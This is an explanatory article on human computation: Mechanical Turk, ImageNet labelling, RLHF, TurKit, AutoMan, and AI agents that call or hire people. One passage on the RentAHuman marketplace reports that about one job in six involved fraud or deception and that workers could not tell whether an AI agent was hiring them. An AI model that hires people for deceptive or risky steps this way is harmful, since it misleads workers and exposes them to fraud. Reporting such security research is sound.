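# Human computation and crowd computing: people as components of computational systems, and what this means for human feedback in AI training

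## What human computation is and how it entered AI training

In human computation, people carry out steps of a process that a computer system directs. For example, a program that can't reliably tell whether a photograph shows a dog can send the photograph to a person and continue with their yes-or-no answer. Some people do this work for money, some as volunteers, and some by playing games that produce useful answers as a by-product. Since the late 2000s, researchers have used such systems to label training data for AI models. Developers of large language models now also use them to collect human judgments, which they use to shape a model's behaviour.

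Before mechanical tabulation, "computer" was a job title. *Human Computation*, a 2011 textbook by Law and von Ahn, describes how these human computers worked. Three astronomers calculated the path of Halley's comet in 1758. The Mathematical Tables Project, which began in 1938, employed more than 450 people who knew little mathematics. The scientist in charge broke a formula into simple operations, gave each person a "computing plan" with instructions for every step, and combined the results. To catch mistakes, two people sometimes did the same calculation separately while a third compared their results. Dividing the work, writing instructions and collecting duplicate answers are still most of what a modern system does with people.

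### Three definitions

The modern meaning of "human computation" dates from 2005, when Luis von Ahn's doctoral thesis, *Human computation*, defined it as "utilizing human processing power to solve problems that computers cannot yet solve". In the same year, Gentry, Ramzan and Stubblebine's *Secure Distributed Human Computation* proposed giving problems such as image analysis and speech recognition to large numbers of people, who would supply candidate solutions. The three knew of no earlier formal study of the idea. In a 2007 talk, *Human Computation*, von Ahn described treating human brains as processors in a distributed system, each doing a small part of a massive computation, though people, unlike computer processors, need an incentive to take part.

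Because the thesis definition includes the word "yet", what it covers changes as software improves. Von Ahn's standard example was naming the objects in a picture. Software now does this routinely, so the same work would no longer qualify.

Law and von Ahn avoid this by starting from computation. They define computation as mapping an input to an output by "an explicit, finite set of instructions", that is, an algorithm, and human computation as computation that people carry out. Someone who multiplies two numbers on request is computing, even if a machine could do it faster. The definition excludes SETI@home, in which volunteers lent their idle home computers to the search for extraterrestrial signals, because the computers did all the work. It also excludes a person who merely carries a phone with an air sensor through a city, but includes one who decides where and when to measure.

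The term "explicit" is difficult to apply here because nobody can write down the instructions by which a person recognises a dog. Law and von Ahn therefore let the size of a basic step vary with the application. In arithmetic a step may be one addition, while in image labelling it is the whole act of looking at a picture and producing a tag. The explicit instructions specify how the steps fit together, but not how the person carries out each one. This hardly matters for sums, but when people judge quality, most of the interesting work happens within a step.

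*Human Computation*, a 2011 survey of the field by Quinn and Bederson, compared existing definitions and drew two conditions from them. The problem must fit the general paradigm of computation, so that computers might someday solve it, and the computational system or process must direct the people's participation. PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages by the links people have made between them, fails the second condition because people made those links for their own reasons, some of them before the algorithm existed. Wikipedia also fails it, because its contributors decide for themselves which articles to write. Quinn and Bederson call this distinction subtle, but argue that a computer that chose its own tasks would no longer be a computer. Law and von Ahn draw a similar but less sharp distinction. They see control as a matter of degree, since Wikipedia has rules too, and place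 human computation towards the more controlled end.

### Crowdsourcing and crowd computing

Two related terms are often used in place of human computation. One is crowdsourcing, which means offering work to a large, open group of people instead of a named employee or contractor. IEEE's *Crowdsourcing* records that the journalist Jeff Howe coined the word in a 2006 *Wired* article. A good example of crowdsourcing is InnoCentive, a website where companies posted research problems for anyone to solve. *Jeff Howe on crowdsourcing* (Zuckerman, 2009) retells Howe's story of Ed Melcarek, a freelance engineer in Ontario who had been installing heating and air-conditioning systems and who solved eight major problems on the site. Melcarek decided for himself how to work on each problem, without a program directing his steps.

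Crowdsourcing concerns who may take the work, and human computation concerns what directs it. Quinn and Bederson write that crowdsourcing replaces employees with members of the public, whereas human computation replaces computers with people. Either can occur without the other. Law and von Ahn note that a system can still be human computation if it assigns tasks to staff hired through résumés and interviews, and Quinn and Bederson imagine an automated service with a single translator behind it.

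The survey *Crowdsourcing Systems on the World-Wide Web* uses "crowdsourcing" more broadly, for any system that enlists a crowd to help solve a problem defined by the system's owners, provided it also deals with recruiting people, deciding what they can contribute, combining the contributions and evaluating them. This definition includes Wikipedia, the Linux operating system and von Ahn's image-labelling ESP Game, and it treats "human computation" as another name for crowdsourcing. It is useful for comparing how websites attract contributors, but it obscures differences in who or what controls the work, which matter when a program uses the answers.

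Crowd computing is a broader term still. *Heads in the Cloud* (Miller, Little and colleagues, 2010) uses it for the interaction of large numbers of people through software and networks. The paper presents it as the human analogue of cloud computing, because a programmer can rent more or less human perception and intelligence as needed, just as they can rent storage. One of its examples is Intrade, a prediction market where people traded bets on future events. The traders interacted through software, but they chose their own bets and no algorithm assigned the work.

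Miller and colleagues use "human computation" for the variant in which software coordinates many small contributions from people to solve a problem that software alone cannot. Their example is VizWiz, a phone application for blind people. The user takes a photograph and records a spoken question, and the application sends both to sighted people on the web. In a field deployment, users waited just over two minutes on average for a first answer. Each question cost about seven cents and received an average of 3.3 answers.

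Usage has never quite settled. Miller's later talk *Crowd Computing* used the wider term for systems like VizWiz. *The case for crowd computing* (Murray, Yoneki and Crowcroft, 2010) used it for pooling processing power from mobile devices whose owners happen to meet, which is closer to SETI@home than to work done by people.

### How a microtask platform works

A program that sends questions to people needs a way to find them. In November 2005, Amazon opened a marketplace for this called Mechanical Turk, which it has since moved to close. It is named after a chess-playing automaton of 1769 that hid a human player. Amazon Web Services' launch notice, *Announcing Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2005), described a reversal of the usual roles, in which a program "could ask a human being to perform a task and return the results".

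The need first arose within Amazon. Jeff Barr and Luis Felipe Cabrera, two of its employees, explained in ACM Queue in 2006 that the company had millions of small jobs that software did poorly. Merchants supplied conflicting descriptions of the same product. Someone had to tell whether the text in scanned Japanese books ran down the page or across it, and choose the best street photograph for each address in a business directory. Each job could be understood without much context, and the amount of work varied too much from day to day for Amazon to simply adjust its staffing.

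The unit of work on the platform was the microtask, a small, self-contained and separately paid piece of work that Amazon called a human intelligence task, or HIT. A requester posted and paid for the task, and a worker did it. A job went through the following steps.

1. The requester wrote the question, set a price of one cent or more, and deposited enough money to pay for all the work, plus Amazon's fee, then 10 percent.
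2. The requester's program posted the task through an API, an interface that lets one program send commands to another. As Amazon Web Services' *Creating HITs* sets out, the command held the question, the reward, the time limits, the number of workers who should answer, and any qualifications they needed, such as a test of reading French.
3. Workers looked through the tasks on the website, accepted the ones they wanted, and submitted their answers.
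4. The program checked at intervals for finished work, and the requester approved or rejected each answer.
5. Approval released the money. Amazon Web Services' *approveAssignment* describes two payments from the requester's account, the reward to the worker and the fee to Amazon. A worker whose answer the requester rejected received nothing.

Amazon Web Services' *HIT* describes two time limits on every task. One set how long a worker had to finish the task after accepting it. The other set how long the task stayed on offer, after which it disappeared from the site even if too few people had done it. Requesters had a time limit too. Amazon Web Services' *Approving and rejecting work* states that an answer was approved automatically if the requester did not review it within a set delay.

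To guard against careless work, a requester could pay several workers to answer the same question. Combining their answers is called aggregation. In Barr and Cabrera's example, the question is whether a picture contains a dog. The requester asks for five workers, the platform never gives the task to the same worker twice, and the program accepts an answer once three of the five agree. Barr and Cabrera note that when too few workers agree, the question itself is often ambiguous.

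The work was cheap. Quinn and Bederson cite a figure that about 90 percent of tasks paid ten cents or less. It was also easy to program. Barr and Cabrera wrote that, from the application's side, the exchange is much like a remote procedure call, the standard way for a program to run a function on another machine and get the result back.

Unlike an ordinary function, the workers could still choose what to work on. Given Quinn and Bederson's remark about computers that choose their tasks, this ought to count against classifying Mechanical Turk as human computation. The likely reply is that a worker only chose among questions that someone else had written, whereas a Wikipedia author decides what the questions are.

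### From answers to training labels

A VizWiz user asks what is in a photograph, and the exchange ends when they get an answer. In machine learning, the same kind of answer can also be used to train a model. In supervised learning, a model learns from examples labeled with the right output, such as pictures labeled "cat", and somebody has to add the labels. Law and von Ahn observe that researchers had long paid a few people to do this by hand, and that these people were "essentially acting as human computers". An annotator, in this sense, is a person who labels, compares or rates data or model outputs that developers use to train or test AI.

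Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues used the microtask platform Mechanical Turk to build ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs they introduced in 2009. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by meaning, and gathered candidate pictures for each category from image search engines. Many of the candidates were wrong, so the team gave Mechanical Turk workers sets of pictures with a definition of the category, and the workers marked the pictures that showed it.

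Deng and colleagues varied the number of votes per picture because workers agree much less readily about Burmese cats than about cats, so three matching votes are stronger evidence for "cat" than for "Burmese cat". For each category, the team first had at least ten people vote on a small sample of pictures and used those votes to estimate how far a given pattern of answers could be trusted. They then collected votes on each remaining picture until the confidence was high enough. An independent group checked 80 categories of mammals and vehicles and found that, on average, 99.7 percent of the pictures were in the right category.

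The first version of ImageNet held 3.2 million pictures in more than 5,000 categories, and the collection later grew to about 14 million. In 2012 a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, trained on about 1.2 million pictures that people had checked, won the annual ImageNet competition. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for about 15 percent of the test pictures, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. This result did much to turn the field towards deep learning.

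Miller and colleagues wrote in 2010 that data from systems like VizWiz might eventually help AI replace some or all of the people in them. Mistakes matter more when people's answers are used to train a model. A wrong answer in VizWiz misleads one user once, but a model learns the mistakes that many annotators share and may repeat them to everyone who uses it.

### Human feedback in the training of language models

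Unlike a photograph of a Burmese cat, a reply to a request for advice has no correct label, and it is hard to write down in advance what would make one reply better than another. Language model developers therefore have people judge the model's output. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which in outline has four steps.

1. Annotators read a prompt and two outputs that a model has written in response, and choose the better one. Each such choice is a preference comparison.
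2. The developer combines the choices of many annotators, often just by pooling them in one data set.
3. The developer fits a reward model to the data. This is a second model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a score, and the fitting adjusts it until the outputs that people preferred tend to score higher.
4. The developer trains the language model to write outputs that the reward model scores highly.

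The annotators see only a small share of what the language model writes during training. The reward model scores the rest, which makes the method affordable.

The first step is structured like a microtask, with a question, a restricted set of answers and a written guideline. It is still human computation when the developer picks contractors as annotators, since Law and von Ahn's definition does not require an open call. Quinn and Bederson's conditions are harder to apply. The developer's system directs the people, as one condition requires, but the problem must also be one that a computer might someday solve. Developers treat "which of these do you prefer?" as such a problem when they train a reward model, but it is not obvious that it is one, because the answer depends on who is asked.

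### A person as a component

A programmer who puts a person where a function call would go, on Mechanical Turk or in RLHF, makes six assumptions. The first three are that the person receives a complete question and returns an answer in the form the program expects, that the requester sets the price before work starts, and that the answer arrives within a known time limit. The fourth is that errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make the next person more likely to make the same one. The last two are that any qualified worker will do as well as another, and that workers have no interests of their own that affect their answers.

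## How a program calls a person

### A person as an oracle

Computer scientists have long studied what a program could do with an oracle, a black box that answers a certain kind of question in one step. In *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, Shahaf and Amir (2007) replace the oracle with a person. The result is a human-assisted Turing machine, an extension of the standard mathematical model of a computer. An algorithm's complexity is then a pair of numbers, one for human effort and one for machine effort. Separate numbers are useful because a human step can take as long as billions of machine steps.

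Crouser, Ottley and Chang (2013) explain the trade-off in *Balancing Human and Machine Contributions in Human Computation Systems* with one of Shahaf and Amir's problems, in which every item above an unknown threshold belongs to one class and the rest belong to another. Suppose 1,000 photographs each have a blur score, and those above some unknown score are too blurred to use. A person can see whether a given photograph is usable. A simple program sends the person all 1,000. A better one first sorts them by score, which takes a computer roughly 10,000 steps, and then sends only the middle photograph. If that one is usable, so is every sharper one, and the program repeats the step with the blurrier half. The program needs only ten answers to label all 1,000 photographs.

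This only works if the person is always right. Someone who is right 95 percent of the time has about a 60 percent chance of getting ten answers in a row right. Each answer also matters more when an algorithm asks for fewer of them. A mistake on the first photograph can put the wrong label on as many as half of the others, whereas it would affect only one label if the person judged every photograph separately.

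Shahaf and Amir did not assume that people are perfect. Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, sets out their definitions. In the basic version, the person correctly answers certain types of yes-or-no question in constant time. The other versions attach something to each type of question:

- a function f, so that a question of length n takes the person f(n) time;
- a probability p that the person's answer is correct;
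- a utility function u, to capture the fact that people do better on tasks that pay.

In all of these versions the number depends on the type of question, not on the person's condition. Crouser, Ottley and Chang object that people become slower and less accurate when they get tired or bored. They also point out that a person may need more information before answering. An oracle can't ask for it, because by definition it works only from the input.

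Yampolskiy also represents a person as a function that takes one string of text and returns another, and he has to specify whose answer it returns. His HumanBest function can do whatever any human mind can do. HumanAverage returns the average decision of all human minds, as their number goes to infinity. A requester can't call either function, because a real task goes to whoever accepts it. In *Toward complexity measures for systems involving human computation*, Crouser, Hescott and Chang (2014) used an oracle model more practically, to compare how several well-known systems use human work.

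### Stored answers and fresh answers

In a more recent model, the oracle is an AI system. *Computing with Stochastic Oracles in AI-Augmented Computation* (Wang, 2026) studies programs that call a system whose answers vary from one call to the next. An earlier account of the model, *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026), measures the resources a call uses in tokens, the fragments of text that go into and come out of a language model. A program can count tokens exactly but has no comparable measure of a person's effort, since the time between accepting a task and submitting it may include breaks.

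Wang distinguishes two kinds of oracle. A cached-response oracle returns its first answer whenever the program repeats a question. A fresh-response oracle draws a new, independent answer each time, so repeating a question provides new evidence only with this kind.

For example, suppose half of all programs contain a bug, and a language model reports a bug in 80 percent of the programs that have one and 30 percent of those that don't. Someone who relies on one answer will be right 75 percent of the time, and asking again won't help if the system returns a stored answer. Taking the majority of three fresh answers raises the accuracy to 84 percent. Wang proves that in cases like this the chance of error falls exponentially with the number of fresh answers.

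Someone who gets the same question twice may repeat their first answer from memory, or may think again and change it. Asking a different person is closer to getting a fresh response, but the two answers aren't independent if both people share a misunderstanding. Software that calls people has to decide when to reuse an old answer and when to pay for a new one.

### TurKit: a program that stops instead of waiting

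Most requesters on Mechanical Turk posted large batches of independent tasks, such as labelling 1,000 images. Little, Chilton and colleagues (2010) wanted to write programs in which one worker's answer affected the next question. Their toolkit, TurKit, extended JavaScript with functions that posted a question to Mechanical Turk and returned the answer.

Their opening example is about ten lines long. A loop runs five times, each time asking a worker what is fun to see in New York City and showing them the ideas so far. The script then sorts the five ideas with JavaScript's built-in sort function. Sorting requires a rule for deciding which of two items comes first, and here that rule is a call to workers, who vote for the better of the two ideas. The vote function buys three votes and, if they disagree, keeps buying more until one idea has three.

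A worker may take minutes or hours to answer, and an ordinary program would keep its progress in memory while it waited. If the computer restarted or the program hit a bug, the requester would lose answers they had already paid for. This was a real risk for TurKit scripts, which could involve hundreds of people over several days.

Little and colleagues solved this by letting the program crash. The programmer puts the command "once" before any step that costs money, and the script then runs as follows.

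1. The script posts a question, and "once" saves the task's identification number in a database.
2. The script checks for an answer. If there is none, it stops.
3. After a set interval, TurKit runs the script again from the first line. At the first "once", it finds the saved number and doesn't post the task again.
4. If the answer has arrived, the script saves it and goes on to the next question. Otherwise it stops and TurKit tries again later.

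The script can repeat the cheap steps without harm, and it never pays for the same answer twice. In Wang's terms, "once" turns a fresh response into a cached one. The programmer can also fix a mistake between runs, or add a line that prints an earlier result, without buying the answers again.

The method only works if the script takes the same path each time it runs. Quicksort, for example, is a standard sorting method that picks one item at random, called the pivot, and compares every other item with it. Quicksort then splits the other items into those that rank below the pivot and those that rank above it, and sorts each group in the same way. If a rerun picked a different pivot, the script would match the saved votes to the wrong pairs. The random choice therefore needs a "once" too, even though it costs nothing. TurKit's users often missed this, and Little and colleagues eventually changed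 the random-number function so that it repeated its choices automatically.

Little and colleagues reported on 20 experiments from one year of TurKit use, including brainstorming, photo sorting and reading blurred text. The experiments posted 3,829 tasks and received 29,731 answers for $364.85, about 1.2 cents per answer. The first answer to a one-cent task arrived after four minutes on average, and after seven seconds in the fastest case. The largest script posted 956 tasks, and replaying it from the beginning took 10.6 seconds, which was shorter than almost any wait for a worker. A script that ran indefinitely would eventually become too slow to replay, so they recommended TurKit for prototypes more than for large production systems.

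### The price of sorting five items

We can use these figures to estimate how much money and time a human function call takes. The table assumes that the program sorts five ideas with quicksort, that each comparison takes exactly three votes at one cent each, and that each wait lasts four minutes. A pivot from the middle of the order splits the items evenly, so the sort needs fewer comparisons than it would with a pivot from either end.

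| | Fewest | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 6 | 7.4 | 10 |
| Votes | 18 | 22.2 | 30 |
| Cost before Amazon's fee | 18 cents | 22 cents | 30 cents |
| Delay, one comparison at a time | 24 minutes | 30 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Delay, comparisons with the same pivot posted together | 8 minutes | 11 minutes | 16 minutes |

The delays are underestimates because four minutes was the average time to a task's first answer, and a comparison needs at least three answers. When the script posts several comparisons together, it also has to wait for the slowest one. If workers disagree, a comparison can take five votes, which raises the maximum cost to 50 cents. Collecting the ideas adds five more calls, which the script has to make one at a time because each worker sees the earlier answers.

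JavaScript's built-in sort function makes one comparison at a time, so Little and colleagues wrote a parallel quicksort for TurKit that posts comparisons together. A programmer sorting numbers rarely needs to consider whether comparisons run one at a time, because a computer sorts five numbers in far less than a thousandth of a second.

Quicksort also depends on consistent answers. Voters may prefer the High Line to the Met, the Met to Coney Island, and Coney Island to the High Line. If the Met is the pivot, the program never has voters compare Coney Island with the High Line, so it ranks the High Line first. If the High Line is the pivot, it ranks Coney Island first. The program reports no error in either case.

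### AutoMan: buying answers up to a confidence level

A TurKit programmer still had to choose the payment, the time limit and the number of votes. Barowy, Curtsinger and colleagues (2012) set out to automate all three with *AutoMan*, an extension of the programming language Scala. The programmer writes a question with its possible answers, sets a budget and a confidence level (95 percent by default), and calls the question like any other function. The rest of the program keeps running until it needs the answer.

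In an AutoMan example on Scaladex, an index of Scala software, workers choose which of five characters does not belong: Oscar the Grouch, Kermit the Frog, SpongeBob SquarePants, Cookie Monster or the Count. The budget is $5. AutoMan first calculates how many matching answers would be unlikely to occur by chance. If n workers choose at random among k options, the probability that they all choose the same one is k(1/k)^n, and AutoMan's confidence is 1 minus this probability. With five options, three matching answers give 96 percent confidence, so AutoMan starts by buying three. If the workers disagree, it calculates how many more answers it needs and buys those.

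A yes-or-no question needs six matching answers to pass 95 percent confidence, because two people who guess will often agree. Barr and Cabrera's rule for the dog picture accepts an answer once three of five workers agree. This offers no protection against guessing, because five people tossing coins will always produce at least three matching answers.

AutoMan's confidence level is based on the chance that random guesses would have produced the agreement, but it is easily mistaken for the probability that the answer is correct. If three workers misread the question in the same way and give the same wrong answer, the level is still 96 percent. The calculation also can't distinguish a hard question from a badly written one. In one test, workers counting the spoiled apples in a picture disagreed about what "spoiled" meant and split almost evenly between two answers. AutoMan kept buying answers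 until one was far enough ahead. Barowy and colleagues say the system handled this correctly, which is true of the statistics, but a human supervisor might have rewritten the question.

AutoMan finds the price by trial. If nobody takes a task within the time limit, AutoMan multiplies the pay and the time limit by the same factor and posts the task again. A large factor reaches an acceptable price quickly, but it gives workers a reason to hold out for more. The largest factor that avoids this is 1 divided by the probability that the task will still be available in the next round. If that probability is one half, AutoMan can at most double the pay. A worker who waits then has an even chance of earning twice as much, which is no better on average than taking the task now.

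Requesters can also pay for speed. AutoMan has a setting for the value of the programmer's time, and a higher value makes it post more tasks at once. At the default value, the minimum wage, a question like the one about the five characters took between one and three hours. At $50, two runs took 68 and 168 seconds.

In the largest demonstration, workers read licence plates from 72 very difficult photographs. Barowy and colleagues ran the program twice on the same photographs. The answers were right 91.6 percent of the time, at an average cost of 12.08 cents per plate. One run finished in under an hour and the other in under three hours.

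Checking for identical answers works for licence plates and multiple-choice questions, but not for numerical estimates, since sensible estimates will differ. *VoxPL* (Barowy, Berger and colleagues, 2017) presents a separate system for estimates, in which the programmer again sets a confidence level and a budget.

### AI agents as callers

With TurKit and AutoMan, a programmer decides in advance which steps go to people. *Investigation of Human-Computer Task Markets* (Shahaf and Horvitz, 2009) describes a system in which an automated planner made more of these decisions. It assigned translation work to people and machines according to their skills, availability and price, and people then improved rough machine translations. An AI agent, a language model that plans a task and uses software tools to carry it out, can decide to call a person partway through its work.

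Many agents call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between language models and other software. In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) described people to an agent in a similar way. Each description covers a person's capabilities, information and authority. Capabilities are what the person can do, such as making judgments or acting in the physical world. Information is what they know, including private facts and preferences. Authority covers the decisions that need their approval and the information the agent may share. The person fills in a questionnaire, and the system adds the answers to the agent's instructions. The agent then divides a job into steps and calls the person when a step needs their capabilities, information or authority.

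Tang and colleagues tested this with 32 people. Half planned trips and half outlined stories. Each participant did two similar 15-minute tasks. In one, the agent led the work and called on the participant. In the other, the participant led and used the same language model, GPT-4o, as an assistant.

Travel plans met 87 percent of the requirements when the agent led, compared with 73 percent when the participant did. A language model scored the agent-led story outlines 68 and the participant-led ones 59, and 20 independent human raters also preferred the agent-led outlines. Participants reported less mental effort when the agent led the story writing, but the reduction for travel planning was not statistically significant.

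The results support letting an agent organise short tasks like these. They are weaker evidence for treating people as tools in general, because the person the agent called was also the user it was working for. Users have good reason to answer and know their own preferences better than anyone else. The gains may also come simply from an assistant asking good questions at the right time. Some participants said they felt "carried along", and Tang and colleagues suggest adding points where users can take back control.

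An agent inside a company also needs to know which person to call. *A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a directory for this. Each person has a "Human Card" with an address that software can look up, a profile, a list of skills, contact details and a current status. The card for Alice, a fictional senior engineer, lists Python and approving software releases among her skills, gives her Slack and email addresses, and marks her as available. The card has no field for a price, which makes sense if the people in the directory are salaried colleagues.

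Under the protocol, an agent contacts a person when its confidence in the next step falls below a threshold, when the step can't be undone, or when it has used up its allowed number of steps without finishing. It can ask for permission, missing information or a choice between options, or it can send a notice. If the matter is urgent, the agent waits for the reply. Otherwise it saves its progress, shuts down and starts again when the reply arrives, which is similar to TurKit's approach.

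Liang and colleagues demonstrated the protocol on one simulated case. An agent repairing a web service found an engineer named Bob in the directory, asked him which of two files to change, and got his permission to restart the service. Bob was available and clicked one of the offered buttons both times, so the demonstration shows that the messages work together, but it didn't test what happens when Bob is asleep or thinks both options are wrong.

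An agent needs a marketplace to hire strangers. RentAHuman opened in February 2026 as a website where AI agents could hire people, mainly for tasks software can't do, such as collecting a package or inspecting a shop. An agent can post a job through MCP or an ordinary programming interface, choose an applicant and check their proof that they did the work. The site holds the payment until the agent or its owner approves the result. In early December 2026, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertised more than 787,000 profiles.

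The number of profiles is a poor measure of how much work people get. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), Mehta and Deshkumar collected all 303 jobs publicly listed on the site on 20 February. The median pay was $25 per worker. Many jobs were open to more than one person, and the 303 jobs together offered 12,049 places. Workers had filled a few hundred of these at most. Half the jobs had at least 29 applications. Software had posted 99 of the jobs, through MCP or the programming interface. This doesn't prove that an AI agent had decided to hire anyone, since a person can use the same channels. Some accounts did post faster than a person plausibly could, including one whose 20 jobs were typically 28 seconds apart.

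Applicants could not reliably tell who was hiring them. The site's field for the type of poster read "human" for all 99 jobs that came through the software channels. This matters because Mehta and Deshkumar judged that about one job in six involved fraud, deception or some other security risk. A worker who sees only one step of a larger plan may not realise what they are helping with.

### Where a person differs from a function

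Unlike a function, a person can decline a call, and on a microtask platform the program may never receive a reason. The task stays on offer until it expires. AutoMan then raises both the pay and the time limit because it can't determine which one put workers off. Neither change addresses the problem if workers stayed away because the instructions were confusing.

Tang and colleagues include refusal and negotiation among the ways people differ from other tools. Some negotiation happens after the answer. Mechanical Turk workers emailed the AutoMan team to defend their answers or to apologise for misunderstanding a question, because a rejected answer would damage their record on the platform. The program was designed to take multiple-choice answers and could not use these explanations, though a requester would need them to fix a bad question.

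People also remember earlier calls. To raise the pay for a task, AutoMan had to post a new one, and Mechanical Turk would have let the same workers answer again. AutoMan prevented this by disqualifying everyone who had already answered. TurKit could stop workers from voting on text they had written. In other TurKit experiments, the program deliberately showed workers what others had done. People who improved a description of a picture tended to keep the style of earlier writers, and when workers deciphered blurred text, one person's poor guess could mislead later workers. Workers also bring habits from jobs they have done for other requesters, and no single program has a record of those jobs.

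Finally, two people may answer the same question differently, and one person may answer it differently on different days. A command like "once" hides this variation by saving the first answer and returning it every time. RLHF preference data is similar, because a developer can pay for one annotator's choice between two outputs and reuse it in any number of training runs. The stored choice doesn't show whether the annotator was sure or whether someone else would have chosen the other output, so the developer has to pay for another answer to find out.

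## Splitting work into steps for many people

One person can do a job that takes a few minutes. Editing an essay or writing an encyclopedia article takes longer than most microtask workers will spend, so the requester has to divide the job among several people and decide how much of the others' work each person sees.

In the simplest design, workers do independent tasks in parallel, such as labelling 1,000 photographs. The program can post every task at once, and one worker's mistake doesn't affect anyone else's answer. In an iterative design, each worker builds on the previous worker's output, much as Wikipedia's authors extend an article. This takes longer because each worker has to wait for the one before.

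Jobs with several different parts suit a design that splits up the work and then combines the results. For an encyclopedia article, one worker might write an outline, others might each look up a fact for one heading, and another might turn the facts under each heading into a paragraph. The pattern resembles MapReduce, a method for dividing data processing among many computers, except that a person can decide how to divide the job. The outline is the weak point, because if it leaves out an important topic, no later worker will look up facts about it.

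Larger systems mix these designs. Little (2011), in *Programming with Human Computation*, describes one that transcribed handwritten medical forms. One group of workers drew rectangles around the places on a form where handwriting would appear, with later workers seeing the rectangles that earlier ones had agreed on. A second group labeled each rectangle, and a third typed out the handwriting, using the labels to help decipher it.

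### When workers see earlier answers

An early test of iteration gave promising results. Little and colleagues wrote a comment on a student's paper in deliberately bad handwriting and paid workers five cents each to make progress on reading it. After each attempt, other workers voted on whether it was an improvement, and the next worker started from the winning version. The first worker could read almost nothing of the opening two sentences. By the sixth version, the second sentence correctly read "Please spellcheck your work next time", and the final version of the whole comment had four mistakes.

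This test had no comparison group. In *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes* (2010), Little, Chilton and colleagues ran both designs on the same jobs to find out whether it helps to see earlier work. Each design used the same number of contributions at the same pay.

The first job was to describe 30 photographs. Six workers each wrote a description of every photograph, for two cents per description. In the iterative design, each writer saw the best description so far, and five voters then chose between the old version and the new one. In the parallel design, all six writers started with an empty text box, and voters chose the best description afterwards. For each photograph, the writing cost 12 cents and the votes cost 25 cents.

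Other workers rated the winning descriptions from 1 to 10. The iterative ones averaged 7.9 and the parallel ones 7.4, a small but statistically significant difference. The iterative descriptions were also longer, at 336 characters compared with 241, which was enough to explain their higher ratings. The improvement still has some value, since the instructions asked for factual descriptions and a longer text can hold more facts. Writers spent about the same time in both designs, but most in the iterative design could build on existing text. About one in six ignored it and started again.

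Iteration had a clearer drawback when workers invented names for six fictional companies. Each of six workers suggested five names, and those in the iterative design saw all the earlier suggestions. Their names were rated slightly higher on average, 6.4 compared with 6.2, and the last round averaged 6.7. But the parallel design produced the best name for four of the six companies. For a headphone seller, its top name, "music brain", was rated 8.3, compared with 7.3 for the top iterative name, "Easy on the Ears".

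This is probably because people stay close to the examples they see. The first worker to name an online chat company put "chat" in all five names, and so did the next two workers. In the corresponding rounds of the parallel design, only three of the 15 names contained the word. A requester who needs one excellent name and can recognise it may therefore do better with separate workers, even if most of their suggestions are worse.

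The third job was to read 12 blurred passages, with 16 workers per passage in each design. For each word, the program chose the most common guess. Iteration got 65 percent of the words right and parallel work 62 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In one passage, the iterative process got stuck at 30 percent. The passage began "Please do not touch anything in this house", but early workers read it as an offer of help, starting "Please do ask". Their version made some sense, and it hardly changed between the eighth worker and the sixteenth. Several people who worked alone on the same passage read it almost perfectly.

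The program counted a guess again each time a later worker left it in place, so sixteen workers could appear to agree on a word that only one of them had worked out. The way the requester arranged the work broke the fourth assumption about people as components, that their errors are independent. Little and colleagues suggest starting several iterative chains separately and continuing only the best one, so that a bad first guess can't spoil them all.

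Iteration is also slow. Little reports that each iterative run of the photograph experiment took 6.2 hours on average, although writing a description typically took two or three minutes. He warns that the figure is rough, because his program checked for answers at irregular intervals.

### One paragraph through Find-Fix-Verify

When workers edit text, they can also damage parts that were fine. In *Soylent*, Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) describe a Microsoft Word add-in that sent a writer's text to Mechanical Turk for shortening or proofreading. They estimated from their experiments that about 30 percent of the answers to open-ended tasks like these were poor.

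Some workers did as little as possible. One who was asked to proofread a paragraph full of errors inserted only a single character. Others did too much, like the worker who was asked to reword a phrase and replaced the word "dominant" with a list of ten synonyms. Workers also introduced new errors, such as changing an essay on the novel *Of Mice and Men* to say it was about a film.

Bernstein and colleagues responded by dividing each edit into three stages, called Find-Fix-Verify. One of their test texts, a blog post about Apple's new iPad, said that publishers "are going to have to" offer readers something different. A paragraph like this went through these steps.

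1. **Find.** Ten workers mark phrases that could be shorter. The program keeps a phrase if at least two of them mark it.
2. **Fix.** Five workers see the phrase highlighted in its paragraph and suggest shorter wording, such as "must". They can edit only that phrase, and they also vote on whether to cut it entirely.
3. **Verify.** Five new workers see all the suggestions and flag those that contain a language error or change the meaning. The program removes any suggestion that a majority flags.

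The program then combines the surviving edits to reach the length the writer wants.

A worker who both finds and fixes problems can fix the easiest one and ignore the rest. When Find is a separate stage, the program assigns each person a phrase to fix. It can also group suggestions for the same phrase as alternatives, which it couldn't do if five people had each rewritten the whole paragraph. Limiting Fix to one phrase stops enthusiastic workers from rewriting everything. Verify is meant to catch new mistakes, and the program bars the people who wrote the suggestions from voting on them.

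Bernstein and colleagues tested the shortening tool on five texts. It reduced them to between 78 and 90 percent of their original length, at an average cost of $1.41 per paragraph. The median work time was just under two minutes across the three stages, while the median wait for workers to accept the tasks was 18.5 minutes. Paragraphs in a highly technical text took much longer, between two and eight hours each.

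In another five texts, the proofreading tool found 33 of the 49 errors and corrected 29 of them, while Word's own checker found 15. Each of the four it failed to correct was in the same phrase as a more obvious error, which workers fixed instead. Separating Find from Fix was meant to prevent this, but it worked only when the errors were in different phrases.

Dividing the paragraph also created a new kind of error. In the technical text, one worker cut a phrase while another cut its bracketed explanation. Each edit was reasonable alone, but the two didn't fit together, and neither worker could see the other's edit.

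### The price of checking

Find-Fix-Verify has only three stages. In a longer chain, small error rates compound. A chain of ten steps that are each right 95 percent of the time succeeds only about 60 percent of the time, as with the ten answers that classified 1,000 photographs. If each step is right only 70 percent of the time, roughly the rate for open-ended editing, the chain succeeds about 3 percent of the time.

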